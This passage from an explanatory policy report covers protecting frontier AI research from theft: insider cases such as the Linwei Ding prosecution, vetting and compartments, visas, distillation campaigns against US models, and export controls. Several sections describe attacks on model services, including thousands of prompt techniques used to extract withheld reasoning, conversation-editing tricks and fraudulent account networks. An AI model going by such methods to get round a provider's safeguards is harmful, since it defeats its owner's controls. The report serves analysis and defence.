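| ISL3 | Formal compartments, screening of new staff, software that looks for unusual behaviour | No personal devices or memory sticks, clear desks, limits on copying and pasting |
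| ISL4 | Isolated networks, access only in pairs or teams, cryptographic barriers between compartments | Reviews of publications and social media, travel rules, a duty to report relationships |
| ISL5 | Staff with security clearances or equivalent checks, hardened buildings, separate suppliers for each compartment | No remote work on protected methods, restricted travel, living quarters on site |

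Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights. They took 38 from RAND's work on model weights and added six, including drawing secrets out of people in conversation, reading over someone's shoulder and recruiting former employees. The experts they consulted worried most about people, and judged that even amateurs could exploit leaked passwords, misconfigured systems, gullible staff and tampered software packages.

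The report also warns that an AI coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may expose one team's method to another team that has no right to see it. At ISL4, a laboratory would have to give up AI coding assistants that run on outside computers.

ISL1 and ISL2 cost little, and many laboratories may already meet them. ISL3 resembles the practice of security-conscious defence contractors. ISL4 and ISL5 would change how a laboratory works, probably more than the corresponding security levels for model weights, because they restrict what people may say and where they may go. Laboratories may be unable to implement some of the measures without government help.

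The report doesn't estimate how much any security level would slow research. Its 20 experts were better placed to judge attacks than effects on research, because four had expertise in security engineering and four in security leadership, but only one in AI research. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered soundproofing and shielding essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these measures were worth the money.

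### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft of AI research secrets happened at Google. Linwei Ding joined the company in 2019 and wrote software for its AI data centres, so he had legitimate access to much of what he took. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), in May 2022 he began pasting the contents of files into the Notes program on his work laptop, converting the notes into PDFs and uploading them to a personal cloud account. Within a year he had uploaded more than 1,000 files. The charges don't mention model weights, but they say the files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

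Google already had several of the protections that RAND places at ISL3, the level meant to stop insiders. It logged file transfers, limited sensitive documents to staff who worked on the subject, and compared where employees scanned their badges with where they logged in. Ding was one of the staff with access. His use of the Notes program suggests that Google either lacked clipboard controls, another ISL3 measure, or didn't enforce them on his laptop.

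In December 2023 Google noticed that Ding had made a new upload from China. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as chief executive of his start-up, Zhisuan. Google searched his earlier network activity only after that, and found the other uploads 19 months after he had made the first. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge in California on days when he was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

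In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* calls this the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts but upheld the theft counts, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports.

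The two crimes differ in what the thief intended. For economic espionage, prosecutors must prove that he meant to benefit a foreign government or knew that he would. Chhabria had ruled earlier in the case that they don't have to show that the government ordered the theft, according to Courthouse News. But Ding did the copying at issue between May 2022 and April 2023, and the evidence about the Chinese government came from later in 2023, when he cited state policy to investors and applied to a state talent programme in Shanghai. Chhabria wrote that even this evidence merely suggested "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

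On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* notes that the standard range was zero to six months. Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage counts.

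It is unclear whether China gained anything. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding never did what he allegedly intended to do with the documents. A start-up would also have needed a lot of money and a chip factory willing to work for it to build Google's hardware.

Other public cases at AI laboratories are rare, and not all involve China. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had taken confidential files about its Grok models. The shortage of cases doesn't show that theft is rare, because a researcher who remembers a method and repeats it to a new employer leaves no uploads for investigators to find.

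### What trade-secret law can do

American law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't have it and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can sue, and prosecutors can charge the thief. The law barely affects researchers' daily work, and the threat of prison probably deters some people from copying files, but a rival that has learned a method will still know it after a lawsuit or prosecution.

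The law also leaves people free to change jobs. California generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, and engineers may use their general skills in a new job. Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher, moved to ByteDance in early 2025 to lead AI research. Such a move can strengthen a Chinese company without any theft. A court can forbid the use of particular secrets, but it would struggle to separate them from 15 years of experience.

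Prosecutors have had trouble proving that foreign states were behind thefts. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* reports that the Justice Department abandoned its first economic espionage case against a Chinese state-owned enterprise mid-trial. The alleged secret was a method of making white pigment. But sentences for theft can be much longer than Ding's. An engineer named Gong, who had sought Chinese talent-programme money for chips useful in radar and missile navigation, received nearly four years, according to the Department of Justice.

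Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* points out that lawsuits and prosecutions often fail altogether when the thief or the buyer is abroad. Washington has therefore begun to use a 2022 law that lets it impose sanctions for trade-secret theft. The first targets, in February 2026, were a Russian broker and his companies. On 19 October the State Department added Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. The department accuses MiraclePlus of giving Zhisuan seed money. MiraclePlus denies investing and says that nobody contacted it beforehand, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

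Sanctions can cut a company off from American banks without a jury finding that it did anything wrong, which makes them quicker than a prosecution but also easier to apply to the wrong firm. They also strain diplomatic relations. China's commerce ministry promised unspecified "necessary measures" in response and said that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

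### Vetting and compartments

Vetting before employment can uncover false CVs, debts and existing ties to a foreign government. It would probably have revealed nothing about Ding, who began copying files three years after Google hired him. Checks on current staff could have found more, because while working for Google he had an undisclosed offer to become a Chinese company's chief technology officer, spent five months in China and then founded a start-up there.

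Any such screening will mostly flag honest people. Suppose that a laboratory has 5,000 employees and that five of them would steal its secrets. A good screening programme recognises four of the five and wrongly suspects only 2 per cent of the rest. It then flags

4 + 0.02 × 4,995 ≈ 104 people,

about 100 of whom have done nothing. The programme is still useful if a flag leads to a discreet look at someone's file transfers. It does serious damage if a flag leads to dismissal, because the laboratory loses 25 honest employees for every thief and the others learn to hide a trip home or a friend abroad.

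Compartments limit what any one person can give away. Alder's developers might let one team know the data recipe, another the network design and a third the methods for training the model after its first long run. A spy in the data team could then steal only the data recipe. The drawback is that nobody outside the data team can notice that its new method would also solve the design team's problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often have to combine insights from several areas. This makes the strictest rule at ISL5 especially hard to follow, because it bars anyone from working in more than one of the top compartments.

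Compartments also don't stop a thief who takes only material he needs for his own job. In Ding's case, Google had already restricted the documents to people like him. But unlike vetting, compartments work without anyone having to guess who the thief is.

### Publications and universities

A laboratory can give away a method by publishing it. Google researchers described the transformer in a public paper in 2017. That same year, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that later made chatbots much more useful. A laboratory can prevent such disclosures at little direct expense by reviewing papers before release and holding back those that would help rivals most. However, outsiders then can't find mistakes in the withheld work or build on it, and researchers who want a public reputation may work elsewhere.

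Universities have less room for secrecy. A presidential directive from 1985 leaves the results of fundamental research unrestricted unless the government classifies them, so newer rules concentrate on researchers' foreign ties. Universities with large federal science budgets must run security programmes that cover foreign travel and cybersecurity, and a 2022 law bars members of "malign" foreign talent programmes from federally funded projects. These rules can expose a professor who secretly draws a second salary in China, but they can't stop people in China from reading the professor's papers, and the disclosures take up researchers' time. The rules probably matter less for frontier AI than they would have ten years ago, because companies now develop many of the most valuable training methods and no longer publish them.

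### Visas and the supply of researchers

Visa rules work earlier, by deciding who may come to the United States. A proclamation of May 2020 barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, under which civilian technology serves the military. Such a rule can keep out someone sent by a military university to collect know-how, but it can do little about a person who changes allegiance later. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Ding came to the United States for a master's degree in 2010, 12 years before the thefts.

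Deemed-export rules can require a company to get a licence before a foreign employee sees controlled technology. They would not have applied to Ding either, because they exempt permanent residents and he became one in 2021. The rules also cover few AI training methods, although a 2026 government order on access to a model did extend to foreign-national staff.

Broader exclusions could badly damage American AI, which depends heavily on people from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among the top researchers working at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to birthplace, and researchers who publish at NeurIPS aren't the same group as the staff of frontier laboratories. Still, the figures suggest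 that the American AI industry would be considerably weaker without Chinese researchers.

Most Chinese researchers at American institutions stay. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed up 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at such institutions. The sample is small, and a few departures can matter a lot if the people who leave know a laboratory's best methods. But a ban would make far more of them leave, and many would probably take their knowledge to Chinese companies. Beijing evidently wants to keep such people, since it discourages some of its own AI specialists from travelling abroad.

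Nobody knows how much a ban on Chinese researchers would slow American progress. If it slowed progress by a tenth, the United States would lose about five weeks of its lead over a year, the same as if strict security rules caused that slowdown. This estimate doesn't include what China would gain. A ban would be justified only if the thefts it prevented would have reduced the lead by more than the ban itself did.

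### Is nationality a useful measure of risk?

Supporters of closer scrutiny of Chinese nationals have an argument that doesn't rest on prejudice. China runs talent programmes to acquire foreign know-how, its 2017 intelligence law applies to citizens as well as organisations, and its police can put pressure on employees' relatives in China. A Chinese employee could therefore face demands from the Chinese government that a Canadian colleague would be unlikely to face.

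Nationality is still a poor basis for exclusion, even when the difference in risk is large. Suppose that 1,000 of the laboratory's 5,000 employees were born in China and that three of its five thieves are among them. An employee born in China is then six times as likely to be a thief as one born elsewhere. If the laboratory dismisses all 1,000, it loses 997 honest employees to remove three thieves, and two thieves remain.

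Peter Williams, an Australian who was an executive at the American defence company L3Harris, pleaded guilty in 2025 to stealing trade secrets (Arab News, *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities*, 2026). He had sold hacking tools to a Russian broker. Screeners looking mainly for Chinese spies would have had no reason to suspect him.

The US government already tried an approach centred on China with the China Initiative, which began during the first Trump administration. Prosecutors brought a series of cases against academics of Chinese origin, and most of the cases failed, according to an article in The Wire China. Rights groups objected, and the Biden administration ended the programme in 2022. In the same article, Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, says Ding "went on a marketing spree" with the technology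 he had allegedly stolen. Google could have noticed the marketing, the copied files and the borrowed badge without knowing where Ding was born.

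## Copying a model through its answers

A Chinese laboratory can learn from an American model without stealing files or recruiting employees, because the model's owner sells access to its answers. Training one model on another's outputs, called distillation, is an ordinary technique that American laboratories use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model against its owner's wishes, and about how much of China's progress comes from doing so.

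### From prompts to a trained student

Suppose a competitor wants its own model to repair software as well as the imaginary model Alder does. It first chooses prompts, perhaps from public bug reports or its own customers' questions, then sends them to Alder and stores the answers. If it can, it also stores the reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before replying, because they show how to reach a solution. It then filters the data by running every repaired program, discarding those that fail and removing near-duplicates. It may also have another model grade the rest. Finally, it trains a "student" model to produce the answers that remain.

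Some Chinese researchers have described such projects openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November 2026 report in The Straits Times. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because it gets repeated use out of one expensive query.

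During training, the laboratory measures how badly the student predicts the "teacher", the model that wrote the answers. The standard measure is

L = −Σₜ Σᵥ p(v, t) × ln q(v, t).

Here t runs over the positions in the answer and v over all the tokens the models can write. At position t, the teacher gives token v the probability p and the student gives it the probability q. Training adjusts the student's weights to minimize L, which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

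Suppose that at some point in a program Alder gives "integer" a probability of 60 per cent, "float" 30 and "string" 10. A student trained on these probabilities learns about all three words at once. If the competitor has only the text, it has to set p to 1 for the word Alder wrote and to 0 for every other word. The student still moves towards 60, 30 and 10 over many similar answers, but it needs far more answers than it would with the probabilities.

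Closed services return text and at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens, so outsiders have to use the slower method. Someone who stole Alder's weights could use the full probabilities. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that "distillation" originally meant matching probabilities, as in a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. It says "synthetic data" better describes what most laboratories do now.

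The final training step is cheap. If the competitor keeps 20 million answers of 5,000 tokens each, it has 100 billion tokens. Training a student with a trillion weights on them takes

6 × 10¹² × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²³ operations,

about a day's work for 17,500 chips and half a per cent of the work that went into Alder. At an assumed $25 per million tokens, the answers cost $2.5 million. But such a short run produces a strong model only if the student already has broad abilities, and the competitor needs a long training run of its own to build those.

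A teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The competitor can have Alder write the tasks or grade the student's attempts. The student then learns from its own attempts, so it does not have to imitate Alder's wording.

### What the student learns

Distillation works well for skills that a few million examples can demonstrate, such as writing code, using software tools and reasoning in steps. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post sceptical of the American accusations, still calls a frontier model's outputs an excellent and relatively efficient way to start training a model to reason. Anthropic says its experiments found that distilling a frontier model can also help the student model acquire dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, even if the collected answers contain little about those subjects.

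The student gains only part of the teacher's knowledge, because the answers cover only what the competitor asked. The competitor also doesn't get the methods and computing systems behind the teacher. The teacher's safeguards are unlikely to carry over either, unless the competitor chooses to train its student to refuse dangerous requests. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. A competitor can begin only once the teacher is on sale, so distillation alone would keep it behind. This is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that no Chinese model has been at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023.

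In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects defences against distillation to slow intermediate releases first, because they affect post-training, the later refinement of a model. He says chip restrictions have more effect on pretraining, the long first run that a new flagship model needs.

### The accusations

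In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with a cheaply trained model, OpenAI accused it of distilling OpenAI's models (ITPro, *What is AI distillation?*). In a February 2026 letter to members of the House committee on China, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distill its models, including through "new, obfuscated methods" (quoted in Defense One, 2026).

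The same month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It said it had linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms. Some of the request data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

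The White House followed on 23 April with a memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. According to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*, he accepted ordinary distillation as legitimate and promised that the administration would share intelligence with American companies. He did not name any Chinese companies. The memo came out shortly before Trump's trip to Beijing, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

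On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI went further in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and claimed distillation was the "core" of these companies' development strategy. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it left out the cost of distilled data.

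Anthropic's new figures that month, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), were much higher than those from February.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude, February report | Exchanges with Claude, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | 151 million, May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July 2026 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure |
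| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July 2026 |
| Z.ai | not accused | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | not accused | 400,000, 20 days in March and April 2026 |

The figures cover different periods and don't measure how much training data each company obtained. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help with its research and computing systems. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. In one ten-day period Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000, presented Claude's replies as those of its own model, Kimi, and kept at least some for training. One of these customers was probably affiliated with the People's Liberation Army and was analysing surveillance footage of an individual, so Chinese military data probably reached an American company without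 the user's knowledge.

### Beijing's denial and counter-charge

The Chinese embassy called the April memo's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. China's commerce ministry replied to the September advisory within a day. A spokesperson called the accusations baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, according to the translation in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The spokesperson also accused American companies of abusing their market position by excluding whole countries in their user agreements, and Washington of using its security agencies to protect private business interests. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)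 quotes the ministry threatening "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

Beijing counters that American companies distil Chinese models extensively. In at least one well-documented case, the American laboratory Thinking Machines used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early post-training of its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. This supports the ministry's claim that distillation is common practice, but Thinking Machines could do it lawfully because Moonshot publishes its weights. It didn't need the false identities or stolen payment cards that Anthropic says the services supplying Chinese laboratories use. Beijing can therefore cite this case against complaints about distillation itself, but not against complaints about fraud.

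Chinese officials were less dismissive in private. A US official told Reuters that, at talks in Chengdu in July, they said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection. The government documents Reuters reviewed encourage distillation for use in factories but don't tell companies to distil American models.

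### Checking the evidence

Chinese papers and patents prove that people in China train models on the outputs of American models, but not that anyone runs large covert campaigns to collect those outputs. The public has to rely for that mainly on American AI companies, which published counts and examples but not the underlying records, and on security agencies, which did not publish their evidence. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but inventing the details it gave about accounts, dates and techniques would be risky because other providers can compare them with their own records.

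The agencies' advisory contains mistakes that anyone can check. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but most of those models came out after R1.

| American model on the DeepSeek list | Release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
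| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March and April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't match the name of any OpenAI model. DeepSeek updated V3 and R1 during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions. That could explain Claude 3.7 and Sonnet 4, but not Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September, well after the period the agencies give.

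The entries for other companies raise similar questions. The agencies say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve M2, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro a month after MiniMax released M2 in October 2025. Again, the agencies may mean an update to M2. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable came out in June 2026 and Kimi K3 in July, so Moonshot would have had only weeks to use it. The only attempt to copy Fable that Anthropic describes is by Z.ai, which gave up. The agencies' list for Moonshot also includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which anyone may download.

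These mistakes make it harder to take the agencies' conclusions on trust, though they don't disprove that the campaigns happened. The claim that distillation is the "core" of Chinese strategy needs particularly good evidence. The agencies infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show that Chinese companies find distillation useful but not how much worse their models would be without it. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), which argues for sanctions, concedes that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular Chinese laboratory.

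### How much distillation contributes

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot says Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture.

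The difference in computing budgets makes the American suspicion of distillation understandable. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Distillation is one possible way to make up for that shortfall, but Chinese laboratories also develop their own methods, read published research and hire experienced people.

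*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, a 2025 conference paper, tests for distillation by checking whether models give contradictory accounts of their own identity and whether their answers closely resemble another model's. It found strong signs of distillation in most well-known models, but not in Claude, Google's Gemini or ByteDance's Doubao. ByteDance also isn't among the six companies in the advisory, so a leading Chinese company may be able to compete with little distillation. However, the test can't measure how much a model gained from distillation, and models can also pick up each other's phrases from the web, where chatbot text is now common.

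The best available test would be to see how much Chinese progress slows when access to American models gets harder. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* predicts that it would not slow massively. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects a setback that would hurt independent laboratories most, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data. It expects the setback to be temporary, because Chinese suppliers would produce more training data if laboratories needed it.

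In November 2026, people familiar with the companies told Reuters that stronger defences had slowed Moonshot and partly caused the delay of Z.ai's next flagship model, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot had turned to models from Google and Meta instead. Z.ai still released GLM-5.4, an improvement on an existing model, that same week. The companies seem to have lost a useful shortcut rather than the core of their development strategy, but this early evidence is uncertain because the sources are anonymous and new limits on rented chips took effect in the same month.

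American models may also become less important as teachers. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough for developers to distil from them instead of Claude or GPT. If a few Chinese laboratories distil American models and publish the resulting models, the rest can distil those without needing an account with an American company.

### Identity checks and usage patterns

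Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Chinese laboratories get around this by using "transfer stations", which resell access through stolen access keys and large numbers of accounts opened with false identities or stolen cards. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 accounts at once. It now requires users to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and bans those who don't. But a stolen key belongs to a real customer who may already have passed every check, and a banned reseller can open new accounts. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool.

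Laboratories therefore also look for unusual behaviour. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists the signs the agencies recommend watching for, including nonstop activity, new subscriptions that reach their limit almost immediately and many accounts acting in coordination. None of these proves distillation, since a hospital may run a model all night and a new customer may have a large backlog of documents.

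As with the screening of employees, most alarms will be false if distillers are rare. Suppose that Alder has a million accounts, of which 1,000 are hostile. A detector recognises 90 per cent of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It flags

0.9 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 999,000 = 900 + 9,990 = 10,890 accounts,

of which only about 8 per cent are hostile. If the laboratory banned them all, it would throw out 11 honest customers for every distiller, and 100 hostile accounts would stay active.

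A second check helps a great deal. Suppose the laboratory also examines the flagged accounts for shared payment methods, with the same error rates as the first check and independent mistakes. This second check would flag 810 hostile accounts and about 100 honest ones, so 89 per cent of the accounts banned would be hostile. In practice, the two checks would make some of the same mistakes. For example, a large company whose staff share a payment card and run jobs all night might fail both. The calculation still shows why Anthropic tries to trace groups of accounts to one organisation before banning them.

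### Altered answers and hidden reasoning

The laboratory can also leave a suspicious account open and make the answers it receives less useful for training. The agencies suggest varying the style, giving less detailed reasoning or switching the account to a weaker model without telling the user. If Alder's owner did this to every account flagged in the first round, 9,990 honest customers would pay for Alder and receive something worse without knowing why. Varied but correct answers would do them little harm, but deliberate errors could damage their work. The agencies recommend altering answers without notice mainly in confirmed cases. They also want laboratories to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's behaviour, since test results would otherwise be worthless.

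The agencies report that Chinese companies test the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures. A program that doesn't run is obvious immediately, but poor legal advice or essays are harder to notice because nobody can test their quality automatically. Another option is differential privacy, which adds carefully measured random noise to a model's outputs so that each reveals less, but more noise also makes the answers worse for all users.

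Hiding the reasoning harms ordinary users less, because most of them only need the result. Claude now summarizes its reasoning instead of showing it in full. Distillers have responded by looking for ways to make the model reveal the full text. One Chinese laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, and then used the few successful ones in a larger campaign. Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to recover reasoning that Anthropic had withheld. Anthropic has since stopped new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common step in such attempts. Summaries also give customers less of the reasoning to examine when they want to know why a model made a mistake.

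### Sharing what each company knows

Strong defences at one company can send distillers to another. When Anthropic's cyber safeguards hampered Z.ai's attempts on Fable, Z.ai's staff switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, because they judged the safeguards there weaker. Moonshot likewise moved to Google and Meta. Laboratories could respond faster by sharing the internet addresses, payment details and timing patterns they observe, and some do so through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

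Antitrust law makes the companies cautious about sharing information, because exchanges between competitors can look like a cartel. According to Just Security, exchanges about distillation were still limited in April 2026 for this reason. The article's author works for the Law Reform Institute, which has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that narrow security cooperation is lawful, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Washington uses the issue of distillation to unite American companies, Congress and the executive branch.

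Copying through purchased transcripts is the hardest kind to stop. Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had obtained them from apps and routing services that ordinary people used. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that such conversations can come from legitimate accounts. A detector won't flag genuine questions from a real customer, and the laboratory may never learn that someone sold the answers.

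### The legal position and pending sanctions

Distillation is not illegal in itself. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing ones, so a distiller usually breaks a contract, but an American company would struggle to enforce it in China. Copyright offers little help, because American law protects only works with a human author. Trade-secret law generally permits people to study a product they obtained honestly, but not to gain access by deception. The fake identities may therefore matter more in court than the training, and using stolen cards is a crime in any case.

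On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a sanctions bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. It would give the executive branch 180 days to identify companies that run these copying campaigns and the resellers that help them, and would require a public list. Officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, and the president could choose to freeze their assets. Just Security favours this discretion because it leaves room to bargain with Beijing. The bill is not among the three chip measures that congressional leaders reportedly agreed to attach to the annual defence bill.

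Treasury Secretary Bessent said in July that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert campaigns that amounted to theft. Four days later, Beijing told Washington to stop politicising technology and trade, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that the administration had listed no company over distillation by mid-October. The DeepSeek listing that the White House held back in June concerned alleged help for China's military and intelligence services, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026).

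Sanctions would also affect American businesses. Cloud companies would have to screen customers more thoroughly, and firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models might not know whether they could keep using them. An Entity List designation would do little to stop a laboratory that already uses false names to buy access. Freezing assets would put more pressure on companies with customers, investors or bank accounts abroad, and could also reach the resellers who supply the many accounts distillers need.

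## Government limits on who may use a model

Laboratories can ban suspected distillers, but the US government has also restricted who may use a model. In June 2026 it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models without a licence, and Anthropic switched the models off for everyone for 18 days. The government relied on export law, which regulates things that cross borders. Lawyers still disagree about whether a model crosses a border when it answers a question from abroad.

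### Weights, answers and access

Export law covers technology as well as goods. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the statutory definition of technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), model weights fit this definition best. If the laboratory behind the imaginary Alder sends its weights to an office in Toronto, it exports them. If a Canadian engineer without a green card opens the file in San Francisco, the law can treat this as a deemed export to Canada. In either case, the laboratory needs a licence only if the government has placed the weights under export controls.

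When a customer in Lisbon asks Alder to repair a program, a server in Virginia sends her a few pages of text but not the weights. To require a licence for this service, the government has to argue either that the text is controlled technology or that access to the model is itself an export.

Rozenshtein finds the first argument plausible for some answers. Export rules already cover certain equipment and software for cyberattacks, so instructions for building such software might count as technology. That could justify requiring a licence for a working attack program, but not for most of what a model writes. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the June order named the models and did not single out any kind of answer.

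The second argument conflicts with the government's past advice. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that a customer who uses software over the internet, without receiving its code or the technology behind it, does not receive an export. A deemed export also requires a "release" of technology or source code, and the bureau explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release.

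The government could reply that access makes distillation possible. Harvard Law Review answers that the rules exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison is weaker for a company that sends millions of requests to train a competing model, because copying is then the purpose of the access. The June order applied equally to such a company and to the customer in Lisbon.

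Congress has not settled whether a model's answer is an export. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but the bill has not become law. The bureau's November rule also leaves the question open, because it regulates what data centres do with exported chips.

### The Diffusion Rule's control on weights

The Biden administration had tried a narrower approach. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), best known for its chip quotas, would also have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any foreign country. The bureau reasoned that thieves can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly, so storing them even in a friendly country carries some risk. The rule placed no new restrictions on foreigners using the models through apps or programming interfaces.

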